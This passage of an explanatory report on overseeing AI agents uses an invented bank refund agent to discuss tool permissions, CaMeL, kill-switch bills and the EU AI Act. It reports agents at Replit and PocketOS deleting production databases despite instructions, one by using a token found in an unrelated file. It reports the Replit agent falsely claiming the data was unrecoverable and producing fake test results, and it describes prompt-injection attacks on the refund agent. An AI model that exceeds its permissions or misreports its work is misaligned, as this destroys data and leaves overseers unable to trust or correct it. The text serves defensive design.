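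The bank should therefore make its narrowest stop easy to use and reverse. Control Room may allow something similar, because the OpenAI statement reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) mentions pausing jobs as well as stopping them. If a paused job can resume where it left off, a false alarm only delays the researchers, and staff can pause first and argue afterwards about whether the pause was needed.

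Someone also has to be available to make the decision. Earlier NCSC guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, tells organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it. The refund agent works through the night, so the bank must either have an authorised employee on duty then or let the monitor pause refunds automatically. Until the employee or the monitor acts, only the limits built into the payment tool restrict how much the agent can pay out.

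## Deleted production databases: limiting what an agent's tools can do

In April 2026 an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the production database, or live database, that PocketOS, a small software company, ran on. OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to carry out a stop order, so a similar system might not have saved the data even if someone had ordered a stop immediately. Nine months earlier, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, had deleted another live database. Both agents had enough access to delete the data despite instructions that prohibited what they did.

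### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building a web app with Replit's agent. The app used a database inside Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog that quotes press coverage. On 18 July 2025 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the whole database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

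The project was in a "code and action freeze" at the time, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reports that the agent was also instructed to show all proposed changes before making them. Neither instruction removed the agent's permission to change and delete live data, so the deletion was still possible.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and got everything back, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. The agent was wrong about the platform it ran on, and a more trusting customer might have given up on recoverable data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent reportedly produced false test results and fake data.

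The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and promised to isolate the agent from production systems. Isolating it would address the cause, but a newsletter's report of a promise is weak evidence that Replit did so.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. He wrote this the day after the deletion, which Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates to 24 April 2026. Another report gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

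The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) says that it found a mismatched credential and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. To do so, it searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Railway accepted the token. The volume held the production database and the recent backups.

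PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying that the company had "no idea" the token also had authority over everything in its Railway account, including deleting volumes. The deletion was possible because the token had that authority and the agent could read the file where the token was stored. The instruction that failed to prevent this is less well documented. ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user*, an opinion article, says only that the agent had been instructed not to do what it did.

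Crane's account covers a 30-hour crisis. The newest backup he could still access was three months old, so rental companies went into a weekend without records of their recent reservations. Railway later restored the data from off-site copies, according to Particle's news digest *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. It is less clear what Railway and Cursor changed afterwards.

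The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* confirms the recovery but advises caution about the details, because some come from the chatbot's own explanation. The agent's supposed reasons are the least reliable part of the account. Crane had a motive to blame Railway, but the claim about the token's authority is better supported, because the token could not have deleted the volume without that authority.

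A backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it. Both companies got their data back because the agent's actions had not reached every copy. PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the same volume as the database, so one request deleted them too.

### Why the instructions did not hold

The instructions in both cases could make a deletion less likely but could not block it, because the model might not follow them. A rule in the tool itself, like the refund agent's €100 maximum, blocks any action that would break it.

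The difference matters even when a model almost always follows instructions. If the refund agent follows an instruction 9,999 times out of 10,000, it will still fail to do so about once every 28 hours at its full pace of 8,640 refunds a day.

Instructions in a prompt can cover things that code cannot easily check, such as whether a complaint makes sense, and they reduce how many requests the tool limits have to block. ITWeb's statement that "The prompt is not a control" therefore goes slightly too far, but the bank should not rely on an instruction to prevent an unacceptable loss.

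A limit outside the model can fail too if it is in the wrong place. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* claims that Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails", a feature for keeping agents from altering production systems, did not prevent the PocketOS deletion. ChatAI is not an established news outlet, but the claim is plausible because Railway, not Cursor, decided what the token could do. The safest place for a limit is the system that carries out the action, because requests from every program have to reach it.

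### The layers of tool scope

The simplest layer is the list of tools the agent is given. If the harness has no tool for deleting records, the model cannot call one. This works well for the refund agent, whose job is narrow. A coding agent usually has a command line, through which it can run almost any program and contact almost any service, so its list of tools does little to limit what it can do. Most of the limits then have to come from the other layers.

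One kind of tool limit restricts arguments, the values that an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as an amount, a database table or a recipient. A request to delete a volume has to name the volume, so Railway could have let a token delete staging volumes but not production ones. According to Particle, Crane complained that Railway did not separate environments in this way and did not ask for confirmation.

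Separating read and write access would have helped Lemkin. With write access to a test copy and only read access to the live data, the Replit agent could have kept working through the freeze. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes a Microsoft control that can block an agent from changing data in the middle of a task while still letting it read. With this control, the refund agent could still tell customers where their parcels were during an investigation into its payments.

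IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity. Microsoft argues that standard accounts for people and apps are poorly suited to autonomous agents, partly because agents can behave unpredictably. The agent's credentials should expire quickly, so that a token left in an old file soon stops working. Until it expires, though, a short-lived token allows everything a long-lived one would, so an agent with a fifteen-minute token could still carry out a nine-second deletion.

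The sandbox controls which files and programs the agent can reach, and a network allowlist names the outside services it may contact. A sandbox with only the staging job's files could have kept the PocketOS token out of the agent's reach. An allowlist would have helped less if the job required contact with Railway, because it doesn't separate safe requests to a service from unsafe ones. Microsoft sells isolated containers for agents that restrict access to files, applications and the network. They were in early preview in June, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026). Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* reports that Microsoft announced their general release in early October.

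Rate and spending caps limit harm that builds up over many actions. They would not have protected PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database. A waiting period works better for a single destructive action. Microsoft (2026) is previewing one for Entra, its identity management system, that prevents anyone from permanently removing a protected item for seven days after it is deleted. A database host could delay the permanent deletion of a volume in the same way.

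### The refund agent's permission list

The invented bank first pilots its refund agent on about 100 refunds a day, averaging €40 each. The table lists all of the agent's permissions. The figures are also invented.

| Tool or access | What the bank allows | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Read the message that opened the case and later replies to it | Email gateway |
| Refund policy | Read only | Harness |
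| Look up an order | Read the item, price, delivery date and refund status, for orders under the customer's email address | Order database |
| Issue a refund | One per order, up to €100 and never more than the customer paid; only to the card on the order; employee approval above €50; at most €1,000 in any hour and €5,000 in any 24 hours | Payment tool |
| Mark an order as refunded | Change this one field, once, after the payment system confirms the refund | Order database |
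| Send a reply | Only to the email address on the order; no attachments; three messages per case | Email gateway |
| Refer a case to an employee | At any time | Case system |
| Identity | The agent's own login, with tokens that expire after 15 minutes and never enter the prompt | Identity system |
| Network | The services above and the supplier's language model | Firewall |
| Everything else | Refused, including a command line, web browsing, deletion of any record, starting other agents and changing these permissions | Harness and each service |

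The bank can lose at most €5,000 to wrong refunds in 24 hours. The approval gate does not lower this limit, because the agent can issue 100 refunds of €50 without approval. Without the hourly cap, that would take about 17 minutes at one refund every ten seconds. The hourly cap does not lower the limit either, but it spreads the loss over a little more than four hours, which gives a monitor or an employee time to notice.

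The bank has to keep a rolling total of the last 24 hours. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could pay out €5,000 in the evening and another €5,000 early the next morning. The payment tool must also check the total and record the new refund in one operation. Otherwise, two €50 refunds that arrive together when the total is €4,950 could both pass.

The caps leave several risks uncovered. A fraud that stays just below the daily limit and goes unnoticed for 30 days costs nearly €150,000. Once wrongful refunds have used up the day's €5,000, the tool also blocks refunds to honest customers, so an attacker could exhaust the cap just to cause disruption. The caps also don't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address or promising compensation in an email, or from marking an order incorrectly.

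The daily cap becomes much looser after the pilot. At full volume, the agent pays out €345,600 (8,640 × €40) on a normal day, so the cap might have to rise to €400,000. A limit per customer remains more effective as the business grows. With a maximum of €200 per customer per month, an attacker would need 2,000 customer accounts to take €400,000.

### Permitted tools in harmful combinations

The payment tool sends money only to the card on the order, which works as long as the agent cannot change that card. If it could, a hostile email might lead it to edit the record and then request a refund that passed every check. The agent may therefore change only one field in the order database. The bank has to protect the information a limit relies on as well as the limit itself.

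An agent that can read customer records and send email poses a similar risk. Both permissions are ordinary for customer service, but the agent can be tricked into emailing one person's details to another without exceeding either. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time would probably miss this. The underlying difficulty, according to Microsoft (2026), is that agents chain actions across several systems and no single person approves each step.

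The refund agent's permissions let it look up only orders under the customer's email address and reply only to the address on the order. If somebody forges the sender's address, the reply still goes to the real customer.

Checking combinations takes longer as the number of tools grows. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the refund agent's five tools make 10 pairs, and 20 tools would make 190. Some harms require three or more tools. Reviewers can save time by starting with pairs in which one tool reads private data or text from strangers and the other sends something out or changes a record.

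Banks handle one such combination by having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) shows how a company can apply the same separation of duties to agents. A rule in Microsoft's system can define two roles that one identity must not hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. The company can then give each role to a different agent. This achieves little unless the approving agent checks the order itself instead of relying on the first agent's account.

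### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

The limits described so far depend on what a tool call contains. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also checks where each value came from. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two language models.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, explains the steps. The first model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second model extracts information from outside material, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It attaches a label, called a capability, to every value so that it can control how the plan uses that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the organisation's policies.

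For the refund agent, the customer's email is exactly the material that the bank should not trust. The bank would therefore supply the trusted request itself, for example "handle this complaint under the refund policy". A simplified plan might look like this:

```
claim = extract(email, "order number and reason")
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
refund(order.card, order.price)
```

The email can influence the value of `claim`, but it cannot add a line to the program. The card and the amount come from the order database, and a policy can require this for every refund. An email saying that order 4417 now qualifies for €4,000 cannot change the amount. The design would not catch a customer who falsely claimed that a kettle arrived broken, because that email contains no instruction to the agent, so the bank would still need its fraud checks.

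Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while reading material that contains hostile instructions. The test measures how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a comparatively modest loss of usefulness, which is a little less flattering. It also says that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences:

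- tool filtering, which removes tools that the current task does not need
- spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions
- prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching still depend on the model to respond correctly, while CaMeL's protection comes from the structure of the system. That gives some reason to expect CaMeL to work against attacks that the benchmark does not include, provided its policies are complete. If the bank forgot to require that the card come from the order database, CaMeL could allow a card from another source even while enforcing every rule it was given.

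The papers from autumn 2026 try to extend the design. *CaMeLoT* combines it with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. For the refund agent, one rule might be that it must check for an earlier refund before making any payment. Another might be that after paying a refund, it must eventually mark the order as refunded, which would catch a plan that stopped halfway. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the approach to groups of agents. The difficulty there is that a message from a trusted agent may contain text from a hostile email, so the receiving agent cannot simply trust the sender.

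### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

CaMeL constrains a plan, but a company also has to decide how much authority to give the agent. Nadim Abdo, who runs identity and network access at Microsoft, announced a feature called Dynamic Permissions to address this on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). The feature was available in preview by 17 November.

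Under this system, an agent starts with little or no authority and receives permissions for one approved task. The permissions can shrink as the task changes and expire when it ends. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026), a company's policies also prevent an agent from gaining authority its user lacks, and can require a person's approval for actions with larger consequences. The user's own access stays the same. Bradley gives the example of an agent that checks an expense claim, which may need to read the claim but doesn't need to approve the payment.

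Under this approach, the refund agent would be allowed to read order 4417 and refund up to €40 for it, for perhaps a minute. If a hostile email about another order arrived, the agent would have no authority over that order. Microsoft had earlier argued that OAuth 2, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, was not built for agents, which need permissions that are more detailed and easier to change.

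Dynamic Permissions would not necessarily have saved PocketOS. The agent there used a token it had found, which belonged to another job and had not been assigned to it for the task, and Railway accepted it. Narrow permissions for the agent's own identity must be combined with a search for old credentials that it could pick up.

Someone or something must also decide which permissions each task needs. If a language model decides this after reading the customer's email, an attacker can try to use the email to influence the model and get the permission through the normal process. The bank would do better to derive the permissions from its own order record.

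Help Net Security notes that even with Dynamic Permissions, an agent with the right access can still encounter a malicious instruction in a document. Microsoft therefore combines the feature with a system that watches for changes in an agent's behaviour and another that can respond by restricting the agent's access or requiring approval.

Bradley tried the preview on the day he noticed it and was unimpressed. Many types of resource did not support it, and for some apps the software showed only "Unable to check". He expects almost nobody to adopt it in its current state. His test was one person's first look at an unfinished product, so it is weak evidence of how well the idea will work later. A bank considering it now should still confirm that the preview supports its payment system and order database, since adding a resource to the software's catalogue does not make the controls apply to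 it.

### The costs of narrow permissions

Every limit blocks some legitimate work. If a customer has closed the bank account behind the card used for an order, the refund agent cannot pay the refund, and an employee has to take over. The agent also cannot refund a €140 coffee machine, even if it is clearly broken, because the amount is above its limit. The bank can measure this effect by counting how many refused requests were genuine. If the agent refers 5 of its 100 daily cases to an employee and each takes ten minutes, the limits add 50 minutes of work a day, which seems like little work for capping the loss at €5,000. At full volume, the same share would be 432 cases and 72 hours of work a day, enough for nine people.

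Writing the rules also takes time and some skill. CaMeL's policies are small programs. Microsoft's separation rules are simpler, but somebody has to think of each pair of incompatible roles and give it a row in a file for import. The rules also need updating. If the shop starts to accept gift cards, a policy that mentions only payment cards will either block valid refunds or, if carelessly written, let them through unchecked.

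Teams may be tempted to avoid all this by granting broad access at the start. PocketOS seems to have ended up with broad access by accident, because a token created for one small job could do everything. The company could have discovered this by trying the token on a harmless request unrelated to that job. Testing permissions before deployment deserves as much care as testing the agent's answers.

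An agent's permissions tend to grow even if they start out narrow. Staykov's *Your Agent Is Becoming the Crown Jewel* describes a hypothetical agent called Aria that starts with two permissions. Colleagues approve more as they find new uses for it, and after about three months it works across the company's documents, service desk and financial system. Each approval might be sensible, but nobody has approved the combination. If the refund agent gained three tools, the number of tool pairs to check would rise from 10 to 28.

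ITWeb suggests questions that a company's board can ask about each of its databases without buying anything new: which non-human logins can reach it, who owns them, what each login can write, when its access expires and who reviews the log. Expiry is particularly useful for keeping an agent's permissions from gradually accumulating. The bank could let each of the refund agent's permissions lapse after 90 days unless its owner renews it. Before renewing a permission, the owner would check whether the agent had used it and what it would let the agent do in combination with any tools added since.

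## The EU AI Act's oversight rule and the proposed US shutdown laws

The invented bank chooses its refund agent's permissions and expiry dates, but for some systems the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems or put their names on them, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the bank builds its own scoring model and uses it to lend in the EU, it has both duties.

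Neither duty applies yet. The rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts.

The scoring model falls under the earlier date. Refunds for broken kettles are not on the list, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk, and Article 14 would not apply to the bank's use of it. The article is still a useful test of the agent's design.

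### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context. It lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies each item to the two invented systems.

| The overseer must be able to | Credit-scoring model | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | Read the validation report and watch default rates | Know every tool and limit, and follow whole runs |
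| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Form a view of some applications before seeing the score | Recheck a sample of refunds, including those nobody approved |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what risk of default a score of 640 represents | Compare the agent's messages with what the payment tool did |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Set one score aside before the letter goes out | Cancel one refund before the money leaves, if there is time |
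| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stop sending it data and refer applications to loan officers | Block payments, then settle unfinished cases |

The scoring model meets most of these requirements through ordinary office procedure, because a loan officer can disregard a score until the letter goes out the next morning.

The bank's rule automatically declines anyone below 600. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the score, but it does not require a person to read each case. It has a stricter rule only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a match from one of these systems before anyone acts on it.

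The fourth item is harder to apply to the refund agent. The closest thing the agent has to an output is a tool call, which the payment system carries out at once, with no pause for a person to decide. The Act does not mention AI agents by name, so the bank has to decide where a person could step in.

One solution is the approval gate for refunds above €50. Another is to hold every refund for an hour before sending the money. At full volume, about 360 refunds worth a total of €14,400 would be on hold at any time, and an employee could cancel any of them without approving the rest. Customers would hardly notice, since card refunds often take days to arrive. The agent would also have to delay its confirmation email, or the bank might cancel a refund it had already promised.

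The last item asks for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For the scoring model, almost any halt is safe. For the refund agent, the bank has to define a safe state before launch. It could require that:

1. The payment tool accepts no new refunds, and the held ones stay where they are.
2. Ordinary software compares the payment system's list of completed refunds with the order database and corrects any order that still shows a refund due.
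3. Each open case goes to an employee, with a note of what the agent has already done.

The bank could let the agent finish its current case first, but the agent might wrongly refund up to another €100. It is better to let software without a language model clean up.

### How well people override predictive models

Article 14 is based on the assumption that decisions will be better, or at least safer, if a capable person has the power to override the system. Most of the evidence on this concerns predictive models, and much of it is discouraging.

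In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed methods to estimate the effect of the overrides despite these missing outcomes.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' override decisions were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

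Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a different result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which analysed a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment. The recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate. The two studies used different tools and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a bank cannot assume either its officers or its model will make better decisions, and has to measure both.

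An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), reports a success for human oversight at a child-welfare hotline, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

Good overrides are difficult when most of the original decisions are right. Suppose the bank's model and rule get 900 of 1,000 loan decisions right, and a loan officer reverses 100 of the 1,000. If the officer chooses at random, about 10 of the reversals correct a mistake and 90 create one, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 180. An officer who is three times as good as chance would correct 30 mistakes and create 70, which still leaves 140 wrong decisions. If all mistakes are equally serious, overrides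 help only when more than half of the reversals correct a mistake.

The bank can check part of this. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the rule would have declined, and the model predicted that 20% of them would default. If about 20% do, the officers probably added little. If only 5% do, they probably knew something useful. The bank has no similar check when officers decline people the rule would have approved.

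Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that such policies create a false sense of security, help justify flawed algorithms, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

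### Override as a form of appeal

Apart from accuracy, one reason to let people override a model is that a rejected applicant may want somebody to hear their side. EU data-protection law partly guarantees this. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can usually ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An employee with no power to change the result could not provide a real appeal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision of this kind if a lender relies heavily on the score.

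Appeals may also lead to better overrides than general suspicion of the model. An applicant who explains a hospital stay gives the officer information the model's data lacked, and the more successful judges seemed to use such information. The bank could therefore encourage overrides based on a specific new fact and ask for a second opinion on other overrides.

Accountability alone is a weaker argument. A named officer and a written reason give an applicant or a court something to examine. But an officer who has one minute per case and approves nearly everything mainly gives the bank someone to blame. The managers who chose the model and set the officer's workload should also be accountable.

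None of this applies directly to the refund agent, because the bail studies concern single recommendations that a judge could consider before anything happened. An employee who oversees an agent also has to notice trouble during a run and stop it in time, and accuracy on individual cases is a poor measure of that skill.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Article 14 is about the people who oversee a particular system. The US proposals of 2026 mostly concern the companies behind the most powerful models, and whether a government can order them to shut a model down.

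Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu also cites the Commerce Department's export-control directive of 12 June, which led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He complains that the government had to improvise with a trade rule that offered no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

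The bill's text, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would need to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
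- suspend one account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving a service to an earlier version.

The department could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a shutdown order, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government direct access to its servers.

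After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through an audit, system data, an inspection or another forensic review. The company could request reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. According to The Next Web, fines would reach $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying an order to use it.

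This verification would come after an emergency. The text does not require a company to demonstrate a working stop beforehand, although the department might add that requirement when it writes the rules.

The definition of an incident is also weak because it excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the break-in was not an incident. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company and the government should not have to argue about what counts while agents are inside somebody else's systems.

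### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay.

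Paul's objection is weaker against the Lieu and Moran bill, whose thresholds would exclude nearly every company that merely uses AI. His concern about dependence still applies, because a clinic would not have to build a switch, but its prescription software would stop working if the supplier shut down the model it relied on.

The bills differ most on who decides on a shutdown. A company knows its system and can act within seconds, but it may lose money by stopping, and its staff may hesitate, as OpenAI's seem to have done in September. Homeland Security has no revenue at stake, but it would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, so it could not be the first to respond to an agent that makes two tool calls a second. A government order makes more sense when a company cannot or will not act.

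Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's on 24 September. Five days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

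Another proposal in Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would cover models being built as well as those already in use.

### California's order and recommendations

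On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible. The order did not require anyone to install one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that included a similar requirement (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

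The resulting report recommends that developers of large AI systems show they can shut down a model in an emergency. It also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes this as a power to use when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

Under California's proposal, officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on Anadolu Agency. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency services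 office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

California could act on a serious risk, while the House bill would require Homeland Security to find that an incident had already happened. Homeland Security could still sometimes act before anyone was hurt, because the bill would count an AI system hiding something from its monitor as an incident.

Independent auditors would test models during development and after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Auditors may be reluctant to upset the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, CalMatters reports. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself. It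 would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, whereas the House bill allows 15 days.

All of this needs legislation. California's lawmakers can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | California |
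|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop what | Large developers: a whole model, or access for one account | Developers of advanced models: the model | Large developers: the model |
| On whose order | Homeland Security, after an incident | The company itself | State officials, in an emergency |
| How anyone would verify it | Audit or inspection after an order | Unclear | Demonstrated shutdown and independent auditors |
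| Where it stands | Introduced in the House in July | Blocked from a fast vote in September | Recommendations that need legislation |

### Stopping a model and stopping one agent

These three proposals concern a developer's power to halt a model. The bank, as a deployer, also needs to be able to halt its own refund agent, but none of them would require this. Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer, as it would have NIST develop guidelines for organisations on how to find, track and control AI agents. In the EU, Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk.

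If the bank halts the refund agent, the supplier's other customers keep using the same model, including any whose agents have the same fault. A halt by the supplier affects every customer at once, and the bank would have no say in the timing.

A developer also cannot recall a model that it has released for anyone to download, though it can easily cut off one that runs only on its own servers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that "You'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security helps organisations monitor agents, compares a universal kill switch to shutting down the whole internet. He told IT Brew that IT teams should instead control their own agents and keep other people's out.

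Many organisations may be unable to do even that. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a security software company, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company benefits from alarming numbers, but even a much lower figure would leave many agents without a tested shutdown method.

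The bank should also prepare for a shutdown that it did not order. ITPro's interviewees recommend listing every process that depends on a model and having a fallback, such as a model from another supplier. A spare model for the refund agent is useful only if the bank has tested it with the same tools and limits before the shutdown.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a supplier to be able to suspend a single account. The bank should therefore have separate accounts with its supplier for the refund agent, the fraud assistant and the call-centre software, so that suspending one does not stop all three.

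## Claude Code and OpenClaw: approving, interrupting and taking over from an agent

A person can usually deal with one bad action by refusing a request, interrupting a run or finishing a job by hand, without the drastic step of suspending a whole account. Some of the best evidence on how well people do this comes from coding agents. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

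### Which actions wait for approval

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed a person's approval to change files, run commands or open network connections, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The harness held each of these tool calls and showed it to the programmer, who allowed or refused it. A few harmless commands, such as those that only display text, ran without approval.

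This arrangement depends on the user understanding the request, which programmers usually can do. Anthropic decided that it could not expect users of Cowork, its product for general office work, to judge lines of code, so it relied on a closed-off virtual machine instead. The refund agent's reviewers are also office staff, so the bank should ask them whether to refund €80 for a broken lamp, without making them read the tool call.

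In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. Commands in the sandbox run without approval, but they can change files only in the project folder and contact only approved servers. Claude Code asks the programmer for permission only when a command tries to exceed these limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic published no sample size. It also notes that Claude Code's file-editing tools and its connections to outside tools run outside the sandbox.

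Auto mode goes further by letting software answer most of the remaining questions. Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three groups of actions:

- Reading, searching and planning run freely, along with specific actions that the user has always allowed.
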